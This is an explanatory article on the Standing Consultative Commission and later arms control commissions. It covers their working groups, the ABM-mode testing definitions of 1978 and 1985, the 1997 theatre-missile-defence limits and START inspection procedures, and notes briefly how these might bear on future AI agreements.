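# Technical working groups under arms control consultative commissions and their counterparts for AI agreements

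## What consultative commissions and their working groups were

A consultative commission is a standing joint body in which the parties to a treaty decide how to implement it and privately discuss whether each of them is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in 1972 for their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons, and later treaties had their own commissions. Working groups, which were small meetings of advisers and experts from both countries, did much of the detailed work. They drafted text or examined technical questions, then gave the results to the commission. As of early December 2026, no agreement on artificial intelligence has such a body. Any agreement that limited the technology would probably face the same problem that kept the SCC busy, which is that engineers have to work out what a short text requires after diplomats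 have signed it.

### Why the treaties left detail to a commission

The SCC grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) but let each side replace certain old launchers with new ones at sea. Neither agreement specified how to carry out its requirements. Article VIII of the ABM Treaty required each side to destroy or dismantle surplus equipment "under agreed procedures", but none existed yet. The SCC settled how much of a launcher had to be destroyed or dismantled, and how quickly, in the procedures of July 1974.

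Leaving such things open had advantages, which Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, described in a closed hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He argued that the parties must agree on what they are limiting, but that a precise numerical threshold can invite the other side to design around it, while general language leaves room to challenge a suspicious activity. He also warned that negotiators may leave things open simply because they cannot agree, and "solve" the problem by writing that the commission will work it out.

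SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979 but never ratified, relied heavily on the commission. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, gave the senators a list of twelve provisions that each assigned the SCC a specific task beyond its general duties. One such task was to agree on criteria for deciding which future aircraft would count as heavy bombers. Graybeal thought SALT II had on the whole given the commission its proper role, but he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officials in Washington were having difficulty working out the bomber criteria among themselves and had not yet tried to negotiate any with the Soviets.

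A commission was also useful because of how each side monitored the other. Under the 1972 agreements, each country relied on its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the treaties call national technical means, and no inspectors visited silos. Both agreements forbade interference with the other side's sensors and deliberate concealment that impeded them, though neither required a country to change its existing construction practices. The choice of what to limit depended on what the sensors could see. According to Graybeal, American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor from outside.

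The commission gave the United States a place to ask the Soviet Union about construction whose purpose was hard to tell from satellite photographs, without first announcing a violation. In 1973 the United States detected silos of a different design under construction at a number of Soviet launch sites. Silos meant for missiles would have broken the Interim Agreement's freeze, but the Soviet side answered that these were hardened launch-control posts. According to a State Department account that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, further discussions followed in 1975 and 1976, along with a review of American intelligence, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977 on the basis that the Soviet explanation was right.

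### The founding texts

Both governments saw the need for such a forum from the first round of talks in 1969. The official summary of the commission's origins in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes it as a mechanism for problems that "would inevitably arise". In 1979, with SALT II before the Senate, officials told senators it was for problems that "might possibly arise".

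Article XIII of the ABM Treaty is the SCC's charter. It told the parties to use the commission to:

- consider questions about compliance, and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- provide, voluntarily, information that either side thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- consider changes in the strategic situation that bore on the treaty;
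- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems;
- consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Article VI of the Interim Agreement assigned that agreement's business to the same commission. The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), signed on 21 December, then formally created the commission and made it responsible for a third agreement, the 1971 accord on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The memorandum required at least two sessions a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could request an extra one. The two commissioners approved the commission's regulations at their first official meeting, on 30 May 1973, through a protocol of the Standing Consultative Commission (1973). The regulations consist of nine short paragraphs on matters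 such as who presides, who may attend, how to keep records in two languages and who pays.

The Americans proposed dividing the rules between a memorandum and a set of regulations. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *First Meeting of 'Joint SCC Working Group'* (1972) records Graybeal's explanation of the idea at a meeting of a few members of the two SALT delegations on 30 November 1972. The group was drafting the document that would establish the SCC, so it predated the commission and was not one of its organs. Graybeal wanted that document to cover only the essentials, with operating rules in a separate paper that the commission could amend by itself, without formal action by the two governments.

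The Soviet delegation, led by V. V. Smolin, proposed in its draft that the commission meet only when there was something to discuss. Smolin said that if the public heard one government had demanded a special session, people would suspect that something had gone badly wrong with the agreements. Graybeal replied that regular sessions would attract less speculation, and that the commission had so much to look after that it was unlikely to run out of business. The Soviet draft also put a chairman and three members on each side, while the Americans thought two senior officials were enough. The final memorandum is close to the American position on both points.

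### Who met, and at what level

The regulations call each country's delegation a component. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a component had a commissioner, a deputy commissioner, an executive secretary, a deputy executive secretary and advisers. Each government chose the number of advisers, their fields and their home agencies. The President appointed the American commissioner and deputy commissioner. In the rosters through 1979, the American commissioner was a civilian with a general or an admiral as deputy, while the Soviet commissioner was a general with a civilian deputy.

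The full delegations met in plenary meetings, and less formal meetings usually included only the commissioners, their deputies and the executive secretaries. Working groups met "for drafting and other purposes", as Buchheim put it. Between meetings, the executive secretaries discussed procedure and substance with each other. Graybeal recalled that on the most sensitive compliance questions his Soviet counterpart preferred something close to a conversation between the two commissioners, with a deputy and an executive secretary present, though the sides still exchanged formal statements. The sides generally took turns hosting, at the Soviet mission and in an annex of the American one.

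Sessions lasted from a couple of weeks to more than two months. By the 1979 hearing, the commission had held fifteen and was in its sixteenth. Senators mostly asked about cheating, but Buchheim told them that only a small fraction of the discussion concerned compliance. The great majority concerned implementation, the kind of work that needed drafting groups. About half of the compliance discussion dealt with complaints against the United States. He said the Soviets made sure of this by finding something for the Americans to defend whenever Soviet activities became too prominent a subject.

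### Working groups drafted and governments decided

Paragraph 6 of the Standing Consultative Commission's regulations allowed it to set up working groups "to consider and prepare specific matters". The regulations gave working groups no power to adopt anything. A text that a group's members had agreed on bound nobody until the commissioners accepted it, acting on instructions from their capitals.

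The 1972 drafting group had already worked this way. At the start, Smolin asked for confirmation that everything they said would be *ad referendum*, meaning that any agreement was provisional and had to be referred back to the negotiators' superiors. Graybeal agreed and offered, also *ad referendum*, a new draft that merged the Soviet and American texts. Smolin remarked, according to the U.S. SALT Delegation's minutes, that an *ad referendum* marriage was a curious thing, then took the draft back to his delegation. The arrangement let each side try out wording freely. An expert could say that a phrase looked workable without committing his government to it, and could retract that the next week without surprising anyone.

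Commissioners had somewhat more standing but not much more freedom. Presidential instructions extended to individual clauses. In a directive, since released by the CIA, for the talks that led to the 1974 procedures, the White House told the American commissioner to keep the existing wording on voluntary information in the joint drafts of 16 November 1973. When Senator John Glenn asked where the American side decided which compliance issues to bring before the SCC, Buchheim answered, "I do not make those decisions." An interagency group in Washington prepared the facts and options, and the President chose which issues to raise.

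The rank of the officials who signed a finished text varied. Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, the two foreign ministers, signed the 1974 procedures, while the commissioners signed a supplementary protocol on replacing ABM equipment in October 1976. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the 1974 procedures were legally binding, like any other international agreement. The experts' drafts could therefore become law, but only after people with political authority had taken responsibility for them.

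The commission also had no enforcement powers and could succeed only when leaders in both capitals wanted a solution, according to *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *SCC* also notes that neither side had chosen to use the commission to negotiate or amend agreements, although Article XIII plainly allowed it to consider both.

### The privacy rule and the argument over it

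The Standing Consultative Commission met in private under paragraph 8 of its regulations and could not publish its proceedings "except with the express consent of both Commissioners". In practice, the press learned when each session opened and closed and the date and place of each meeting.

Buchheim defended the privacy rule before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee but admitted that he had no complete answer for Americans who preferred openness. He said the commission had worked rather well and that, in his opinion, privacy had contributed a good deal to that. He noted that six congressional committees received any specific understanding the commission reached. He also argued that governments normally negotiate in private, so a body that negotiated continuously, with no end date, should do the same. He made a perhaps better argument later in the hearing, when he said that Soviet officials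 would tolerate almost any language in a confidential setting, including the word "cheating", but would not tolerate it in public. Graybeal added that privacy gave the two sides time to clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing.

These were the judgements of the two men who had run the American component, and nobody could compare their results with those of an open commission. Senator Edmund Muskie argued the other side. Officials kept assuring the country that the SCC had resolved every issue satisfactorily, and he wanted to know what that meant. "The public is left hanging," he said. He argued that people will believe a specific charge that goes without a specific answer sooner than a general defence. He had a recent example. Four days earlier, the columnist Jack Anderson had accused the Soviets in the *Washington Post* of lying about scrapped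 missile launchers, and officials were now giving their detailed rebuttal in closed session. The rebuttal became public in November, with passages deleted. The State Department had published a summary of the compliance questions that July, so the public had more than assurances, though it could not check them.

Buchheim's point about Congress was also weaker than it sounded. Glenn thought the SCC's minutes went to the Senate's Intelligence Committee, but a CIA official corrected him. The committees saw the understandings the commission reached. Intelligence overseers could also read monitoring reports, but as far as Buchheim knew, no committee was regularly told when officials considered raising an issue and decided against it.

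The committee's chairman, Frank Church, read paragraph 8 as requiring both parties' consent before anything could be released. Graybeal said this went too far. He said that while negotiating the paragraph, which he called very controversial, the two sides had made clear that neither commissioner held a veto over his government. Washington could therefore release the results of the commission's work, or even the proceedings, if it judged this to be in the American interest. His reading rests on the negotiating record, since the regulations do not contain the exception, and no case had tested it by 1979. Using the exception would have caused diplomatic difficulty, because one of the compliance complaints the Soviets had brought to the SCC was about the privacy of its proceedings. Graybeal himself favoured saying nothing publicly while an issue was under discussion and reconsidering publication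 once the parties had finished with it.

Some of the finished rules were also secret. Graybeal told the senators that the 1974 procedures remained secret at the Soviets' request, because they contained technical detail. The White House had not been pressing for publication either. In a directive that the CIA released, it told the American commissioner not to bring up publication and, if the Soviets did, to reply that the United States had no plans for it.

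### Later commissions and the surviving record

The 1991 START treaty had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), and New START, signed on 8 April 2010 and in force from 5 February 2011, established the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) continued to serve the ABM Treaty. In 1997, five governments signed regulations for the SCC that kept its proceedings private but would have allowed publication of adopted agreements unless the parties decided otherwise. The regulations were to take effect only together with a companion memorandum. The text of New START, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), went further towards openness. Each country could publish data about its own forces, and either could release the overall totals. Releasing other information gained through the treaty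 required prior agreement in the BCC.

The historical record of these bodies is uneven. Much of the SCC's early paperwork is now declassified, and some of it records negotiations over single words. In minutes of the third session, from the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*, Graybeal accepts a Soviet formula in principle, asks to insert "or destruction" after "dismantling", and establishes that the Soviet word "plants" means the same as the American "major shipyards". No record this detailed is available for the BCC, which has published little beyond short communiqués and a few agreed texts. Researchers have to piece together its experts' discussions largely from what each government later chose to disclose.

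## Deciding which tests counted as missile-defence tests, 1975–1997

The ABM Treaty allowed each country a small defence against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles that carry nuclear warheads to the other side's territory. After 1974 each country could keep one site with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. These limits did not apply to defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, so a country could build anti-aircraft missiles in large numbers, improve them gradually, and end up with an undeclared nationwide missile defence.

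Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred each side from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles in flight, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The testing ban was easier to check because outsiders could observe tests but not the capabilities of an untested system. However, the treaty did not define "in an ABM mode", and officials discussed the phrase repeatedly in the Standing Consultative Commission for two decades.

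The United States had offered its own reading on 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the signing. According to a State Department history printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a radar would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements on a target vehicle during re-entry, when a warhead falls back into the atmosphere. It would also count if it took measurements in conjunction with the test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range. The Americans exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation (recording how a test went). The Soviet side had not agreed to any of this.

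### The SA-5 radar

In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed Soviet ballistic-missile tests and came to believe that a radar from the SA-5, a surface-to-air missile system built to shoot down aircraft, had tracked strategic missiles. The missiles appeared to be re-entering over an ABM test range at the time.

American analysts could think of several reasons why the Soviet Union might have used the SA-5 radar to track its own missile tests. Soviet engineers might have wanted precise tracking data, which the radar was well suited to collect. They might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, or collecting data for a future ABM system or a new system that could attack both aircraft and missiles. An observer outside the country would see much the same radar activity in all of these cases.

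The State Department did not think the activity had given the Soviet Union a working defence. It said the SA-5 would have needed much more testing, of a significantly different form, and extensive changes to other parts of the system, which the United States would have been able to see. No such changes occurred. Even so, Graybeal ranked the eight compliance issues the United States had raised by their importance to American security and put the radar first. He called it one of the most delicate issues and potentially one of the most damaging.

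The United States raised the matter in early 1975, at a special commission session it had requested. Senator Glenn asked whether American officials had been too hesitant about raising issues. Graybeal conceded that they had delayed raising the SA-5, for what he considered good reasons, and compared the decision to chess, where a player has to think several moves ahead. He said officials had to be sure of their facts and look at America's own programmes before making a complaint that might rebound on them.

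The Americans also had to avoid revealing how they knew. Graybeal cited the SA-5 as proof that the commission could discuss a sensitive subject without exposing intelligence sources. An intelligence officer in the delegation advised him on this. Officials deleted several passages around these remarks before publishing the hearing, so the exact wording of the complaint is unknown. The available record suggests that the Americans described the conduct that worried them but withheld the evidence. The State Department's account mentions "indications" that a radar "may have been" tracking missiles during re-entry, but gives no sensor, date or number of tests. Graybeal said the United States could always have shown its photographs, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis, but had not needed to.

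The Soviet side answered that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation. Soon afterwards the United States observed that the activity had stopped. This was the practical result Washington wanted, but it did not establish what the radar had been doing. The Soviet Union might have stopped a permitted activity to end the complaint, or it might have stopped missile-defence tests because they had been noticed or had already produced the data it needed.

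The Soviet justification closely followed the exception in the American statement of 1972. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets had mentioned the statement, and that it may have hurt the United States. Buchheim instead recalled that Soviet officials described their activities in terms that were clearly consistent with American unilateral statements but did not refer to them. In either account, the United States had written an exception that the Soviets could use, while the restrictions in the same statement were not binding on either side.

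### The agreed statement of 1978

The two commissioners, Buchheim and General G. I. Ustinov, initialled the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* on 1 November 1978. It began with the simpler question of where ABM testing could take place. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, in the area where its test missiles came down. The United States identified it as an ABM radar, which the treaty allowed only at an ABM test range or a permitted defence site. Shortly before the 1972 signing, American negotiators had given the Soviets a list of both countries' ABM ranges that left out Kamchatka, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it. An older ABM radar already stood there, so the Soviets could reasonably argue that Kamchatka had been a test range all along.

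The 1978 statement ended this argument by naming two existing ranges for each country: White Sands and Kwajalein Atoll for the United States, and Sary Shagan and Kamchatka for the Soviet Union. A country that set up another range had to notify the commission within thirty days of starting construction work other than excavation.

The statement then defined testing in an ABM mode by its purpose, which was to determine whether a system or one of its components could counter strategic missiles in flight. It also listed the events that counted. An ABM radar counted as so tested if it had:

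- tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, whether or not the interception succeeded;
- tracked and guided an ABM interceptor; or
- tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was doing such guidance.

The definitions of the other components were partly circular. A launcher counted as an ABM launcher if it had launched an ABM interceptor, and an interceptor counted as an ABM interceptor if it had flown from an ABM launcher under the guidance of an ABM radar. These definitions worked well for equipment that both sides already recognised as missile defence, but helped less when the two sides disagreed about whether a radar was an ABM radar. The parties agreed to bring such cases back to the commission. They also postponed the question of interceptors that might one day find their targets without an ABM radar.

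The term did not apply to radars for early warning of missile attack, for tracking objects in space or for monitoring the other side's compliance. The United States claimed these purposes for its new radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, which the Soviets had suggested in 1975 was an illegal ABM radar. These exemptions therefore protected an American radar as well as Soviet ones. The parties also agreed that a radar did not become suspect merely because a strategic missile passed through its field of view while the radar was doing its normal work.

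For the SA-5 problem, the most important provisions concerned air-defence radars at ABM test ranges. The parties could still use these radars to defend the range, to keep it safe and as instruments in other tests, but they agreed not to use them to take measurements of strategic missiles in flight. This agreement applied to both sides and closed the exception in the American statement of 1972. If American officials saw the same radar activity again, they would need to show only that the radar had taken such measurements, and no longer that its purpose was missile defence.

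The commissioners attached one numerical limit, on the "potential" of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had defined potential as average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim 1978) gives the limit for instrumentation radars as three million. More powerful phased arrays could stand only at ABM test ranges. Weaker ones could also stand where test missiles landed if they measured strategic missiles, and anywhere consistent with the treaty if they did not. The Soviet commissioner read out the same terms in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov 1978). The two statements match almost word for word, so neither government could later dismiss the limit as the other's interpretation.

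### The common understanding of 1985

A second gap concerned air-defence equipment operating during ABM tests. In 1978 the parties had agreed not to conduct "concurrent testing" of air-defence and ABM components at the same range. But air-defence crews might be on duty during an ABM test without anyone testing their equipment. An outside observer would have trouble telling whether a radar was being tested or only operated, and so whether the parties had broken the agreement.

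The two sides narrowed this gap on 6 June 1985 with the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III*. Each agreed not to launch strategic missiles to the area of an ABM range, or ABM interceptors from the range, while air-defence components there were operating. The rule applied whenever a launch and the operation of those components overlapped, so neither side had to prove that the air-defence equipment was being tested.

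As an exception, crews could switch on their air defences if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a launch. Their country then had to describe the circumstances to the other side as soon as possible, and within thirty days. Without this exception, a country that responded to a real air-defence emergency would have been in breach. The duty to report made the exception harder to abuse, because each use would prompt questions.

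The commission completed this work during a difficult period. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. Even so, the commissioners finished a narrow technical text and a second one on preventing accidental nuclear war in a two-month session. The Los Angeles Times reported the signing the same week in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

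The understanding governed launches from then on but did not settle the argument over earlier Soviet behaviour. Later in 1985, Senator Steve Symms urged Ronald Reagan to change the government's finding on Soviet concurrent testing from a "highly probable" violation to a definite one (*Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, 1985). The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, an American planning paper for the commission's twenty-ninth session, still lists concurrent operations and upgraded surface-to-air missiles among its subjects.

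Outside the government, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* went further and accused the Soviet Union of repeatedly testing air-defence missiles in an ABM mode, at altitudes above 100,000 feet (about 30 km). Few aircraft fly that high, so the altitude might have been a reason to ask questions, but it was not part of the 1978 definition. Under that definition, an accuser would have had to show what the missiles and radars were doing, and with what equipment.

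### Theatre missile defence

After the Cold War, the same phrase became a problem for American weapons designers. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and the American Patriot air-defence system had limited success against them. The United States wanted better theatre missile defences, which are designed to stop the shorter-range missiles used in regional wars. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but a good enough one might have some ability to stop a strategic missile, in which case Article VI could forbid it.

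The Clinton administration opened talks on a dividing line between theatre and strategic missile defences in November 1993. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part as successors to the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service describes the two main positions. The United States wanted assurance that the ABM Treaty would not limit its advanced theatre systems, even if they had some theoretical capability against strategic missiles. Russia wanted to restrict those systems because it feared the United States might use them against Russian strategic missiles and weaken its nuclear deterrent.

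The negotiators divided theatre systems by the speed of their interceptors. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), the parties would treat a slower system as complying with Article VI if its interceptor stayed at or below 3 km/s in tests and its targets never exceeded 5 km/s or a range of 3,500 km. For faster systems, the Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) repeated the limits on targets but set no upper limit on the interceptor's speed.

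| | Slower systems | Faster systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed in tests | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s, with no upper limit |
| Target speed in tests | Up to 5 km/s | Up to 5 km/s |
| Target range in tests | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| Interceptors based in space | Not in this category | Banned |
| Compliance with Article VI | Presumed if tests stay within the limits | Each country judges for itself |

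### The physics of the limits

Neither statement gives reasons for its figures, but basic ballistics explains them. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends mainly on its speed when the engine stops. Over short distances, its maximum range is about *v*²/*g*, where *v* is that speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile with a range of 300 km, such as a Scud, therefore needs to reach about 1.7 km/s.

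Over longer distances the Earth's curvature matters, and the lowest speed that will do is given by

*v*² = *v*₀² × 2 sin(*φ*/2) / (1 + sin(*φ*/2)).

Here *v*₀ is 7.9 km/s, the speed of an imaginary satellite circling just above the ground, and *φ* is the angle between the launch and impact points, measured from the Earth's centre. A range of 3,500 km requires about 5.2 km/s, and an intercontinental range of 10,000 km requires about 7.2 km/s. The calculation ignores air resistance. It also ignores the distance a missile covers under power, which slightly lowers the speed it needs.

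The limits of 5 km/s and 3,500 km therefore describe roughly the same missile, but having both was still useful. A limit on range alone would let engineers practise against a target as fast as a strategic warhead, because a powerful missile fired on a very steep path can land close to its launch site and still come down extremely fast. Outsiders can check the range limit more easily, by comparing the launch and impact points.

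Target speed matters because faster targets leave the defence less time. A warhead at 7.2 km/s covers 100 km in about 14 seconds, compared with 20 seconds at 5 km/s. A country that had tested only against slower targets could calculate how its system might perform against an intercontinental missile, but it would have little direct evidence, and generals would hesitate to rely on the system.

A site with faster interceptors can protect more territory. In 100 seconds, an interceptor that averages 3 km/s can reach a point 300 km away, while one that averages 4.5 km/s can reach 450 km. Area grows with the square of distance, so the faster interceptor could cover up to 2.25 times as much ground. With enough speed and early enough warning, a few sites could begin to resemble the nationwide defence that the treaty prohibited.

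The experts also had to specify how to measure speed, and they chose a coordinate system that turns with the Earth. Measuring the same flight in a non-rotating system could give a different speed, because in that system the ground at the equator moves at almost 0.5 km/s. That is about 15 per cent of the 3 km/s limit, so the choice of system could have decided whether a missile exceeded the limit.

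They also guarded against relabelling. A missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches if a country had developed or declared it as one, or had tested it even once against a ballistic target. They agreed to assume that space-based interceptors flew faster than 3 km/s, so nobody could place one in the slower category.

### Where the talks stalled

According to *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996), an official report on the session that closed on 24 June, all five countries had reached preliminary agreement on the text of the rule for slower systems. They left faster systems for later talks, and until then each country would decide for itself whether its own faster systems complied.

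Four documents were ready for signature by October, but Russia pulled out at the last minute. It refused to sign the statement on slower systems until the parties had also finished one on faster systems (Cerniello 1997, *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords*). Russia had already accepted the figures, but it objected that the Americans would get legal certainty for the slower systems while remaining free to develop the faster ones, which worried Moscow more.

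Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. They adopted the same target limits for faster systems, banned space-based interceptors, and promised to exchange detailed information every year. The Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) also records their statement that neither country planned to test theatre defences against targets with multiple warheads or against the re-entry vehicles used on strategic missiles. The commission took five more months to put these terms into a final text.

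In the Helsinki terms, the parties accepted the principle that theatre defences must not pose "a realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. They did not define a realistic threat or settle how fast an interceptor could be before it threatened Russia's strategic missiles. Each country would still judge whether its own faster systems complied with the treaty. The United States had already declared that one of these, the Navy's planned Theater Wide Defense, did.

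Politics had influenced the rule for slower systems too. A faster interceptor can defend a larger area, but nothing changes suddenly at 3 km/s. Cerniello noted that the rule covered both the American army's planned THAAD system and the SA-12, which Russia had already deployed. Engineers could explain the effects of moving the limit and ensure that everyone measured speed the same way, but governments had to decide how much capability they would tolerate.

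### What became of the 1997 texts

The commissioners signed the two agreed statements in New York on 26 September 1997. Neither could take effect until a separate memorandum naming the four former Soviet republics as parties to the ABM Treaty also took effect. The testing rules therefore became part of an argument in Washington over the treaty itself. Some members of Congress believed the treaty had lost its purpose and did not want to confirm new parties to it. Others feared that more parties would make it much harder to amend. The new regulations gave some grounds for this fear, since agreements in the commission would require a consensus of all five countries, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet on Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (1997).

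Some critics thought the testing rules would permit so much missile defence that the ABM Treaty would lose its value. Others expected American officials to hold back their own programmes to avoid long compliance disputes with Russia. President Clinton promised to submit the 1997 agreements to the Senate after Russia's parliament had approved START II, a separate treaty on nuclear reductions. The parliament did so in April 2000, but the Congressional Research Service reported later that month that the administration might wait while it sought further changes to the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the agreements never entered into force.

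### Precise numbers or general language

In 1979 Graybeal warned against numerical thresholds, using the ban on testing "in an ABM mode" as his example. But he also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential to prevent misunderstandings and keep an agreement viable. The two positions are compatible if the parties define carefully what they are limiting and use numbers sparingly, though it is hard to decide how much detail a definition needs.

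Graybeal had another reason for keeping some terms general. The 1972 ban on deliberate concealment did not list which missile test signals a country had to leave readable. He thought this was wise, partly because a list of the signals America needed would have revealed to the Soviets which ones America could use.

The SA-5 case partly supports his warning, because the detail that helped the Soviets was an exception the Americans had volunteered. But vague language alone did not solve the problem. The two sides needed more detailed texts in 1978 and 1985, and the useful additions were rules about conduct that could be observed from outside, such as whether air-defence equipment was operating during a launch.

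Another dispute from the same period counts more clearly against him. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators failed to agree on a size that separated the two. The United States announced its own standard, based on volume. According to Graybeal, the Soviets refused to accept it because they already knew how large their next missile, the SS-19, would be. They deployed the SS-19 without breaking the agreement, and the United States could only complain that this was inconsistent with its own statement. A numerical limit, instead of the general term "heavy", might have prevented the deployment. SALT II later set one by launch weight and by throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver.

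A country could have designed around the 1997 limits. The speed limit applied to the speed an interceptor reached in tests. An American fact sheet, *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997), refers to "maximum demonstrated velocities". A country could therefore have tested a missile at 2.9 km/s while believing it could go faster. It could also have used better sensors to give a slow interceptor earlier warning, extending its reach without changing any of the three figures. A limit on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train an AI model, could create a similar incentive to get more capability from the permitted amount. Because the 1997 rules never took effect, nobody found out whether either side would have exploited them.

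The figures also made it harder for a country to complain about another's tests. The parties said that they were leaving the 1978 definition unchanged, but a slower system that met all three limits counted as compliant. Russia would have had little basis for challenging THAAD, and the United States equally little for challenging an improved SA-12. When Graybeal defended general language in 1979, he was thinking mainly about how to question Soviet activities. By 1993 the United States wanted to build weapons of its own and to know in advance that they would be legal, which made numerical limits more attractive.

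## Inspection, labelling and telemetry procedures under START and New START

Under the 1972 agreements, each side monitored the other from outside. START, the 1991 treaty that reduced U.S. and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, let inspectors onto missile and submarine bases. By the time it took effect on 5 December 1994, the Soviet Union had broken up, so the United States had four treaty partners: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The treaty provided for twelve types of on-site inspections and exhibitions, data exchanges and the sharing of telemetry, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), a report to Congress. The United States hosted 30 inspections in 2002 and 30 in 2003.

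This access raised a new kind of question for the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), START's consultative commission. Its delegations often had to settle how an inspector standing next to a missile should measure or count it, whereas officials in the older commission had argued about what a distant radar was doing.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), from the close of the commission's twelfth session, illustrates the commission's work. The Americans had complained that Russia was flying inspectors in AN-12 aircraft not equipped for passengers, and Russia was taking steps to stop. The two sides agreed to measure the height of buildings for rail-mobile missiles to the extreme point. Russian inspectors had found an undeclared Poseidon missile at a museum in Washington, and the Americans explained that it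 was an inert mock-up that had stood there since 1980.

One problem from that session was that inspectors could not tell the first stages of two American missiles, the Minuteman II and Minuteman III, apart by sight or measurement, because both missiles use the same first stage. The United States put a permanent decal with the numeral II or III on the end of each motor, and inspectors could then count the decals.

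The delegations recorded the decal solution in a coordinated plenary statement, which they worked out together and one or more of them then delivered at a formal session. Some of the expertise came from the people who ran the inspections. Kenneth Myers, director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told the Senate that his agency trained American inspectors, handled foreign inspections of American sites, and supplied technical experts to treaty delegations and compliance forums.

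### Counting warheads under a cover

START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. An American Trident II, for example, counted as eight warheads even if it carried fewer. Inspectors therefore had to confirm only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

A missile's warheads travel in re-entry vehicles, cone-shaped shells that protect them as they fall through the atmosphere. The re-entry vehicles sit on the front section at the top of the missile. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, the host country could prepare the front section for viewing in the launcher, near it, in a vehicle or at another site of its choice. The host could also fit the re-entry vehicles with covers that let inspectors count them without seeing their design.

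If a cover has room for two re-entry vehicles, an inspector who counts one cover may have missed a warhead. The treaty dealt with this in general terms, by requiring that covers not hamper inspectors in confirming the number of re-entry vehicles and by letting inspectors view the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones.

The U.S. State Department reported in 2005 that some Russian covers were too large to meet this requirement, and that the covers and the way Russian crews placed them had in some cases hampered American inspectors. In those cases the inspectors could not rule out that Russia had hidden extra warheads, though the department did not claim that it had. Ruling this out was the purpose of the visits, so the inspections had partly failed even if Russia was complying.

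Measuring a cover before installation solved only part of the problem, because the host's crew could mount the same cover higher on one missile than on another, leaving more room underneath, or remove part of it after the inspectors had measured it. The JCIC produced separate procedures for three missiles between 2003 and 2007.

### The SS-18: two objects that were not warheads

Inspectors saw twelve objects on the front section of the SS-18, a heavy Russian missile with ten attributed warheads. Russia said that the two smaller objects were not re-entry vehicles. It had already accepted at the 1995 session that its escorts must demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. The Americans noted at that session that Russia needed no specific treaty procedures to do so, but the commission wrote some in 2003.

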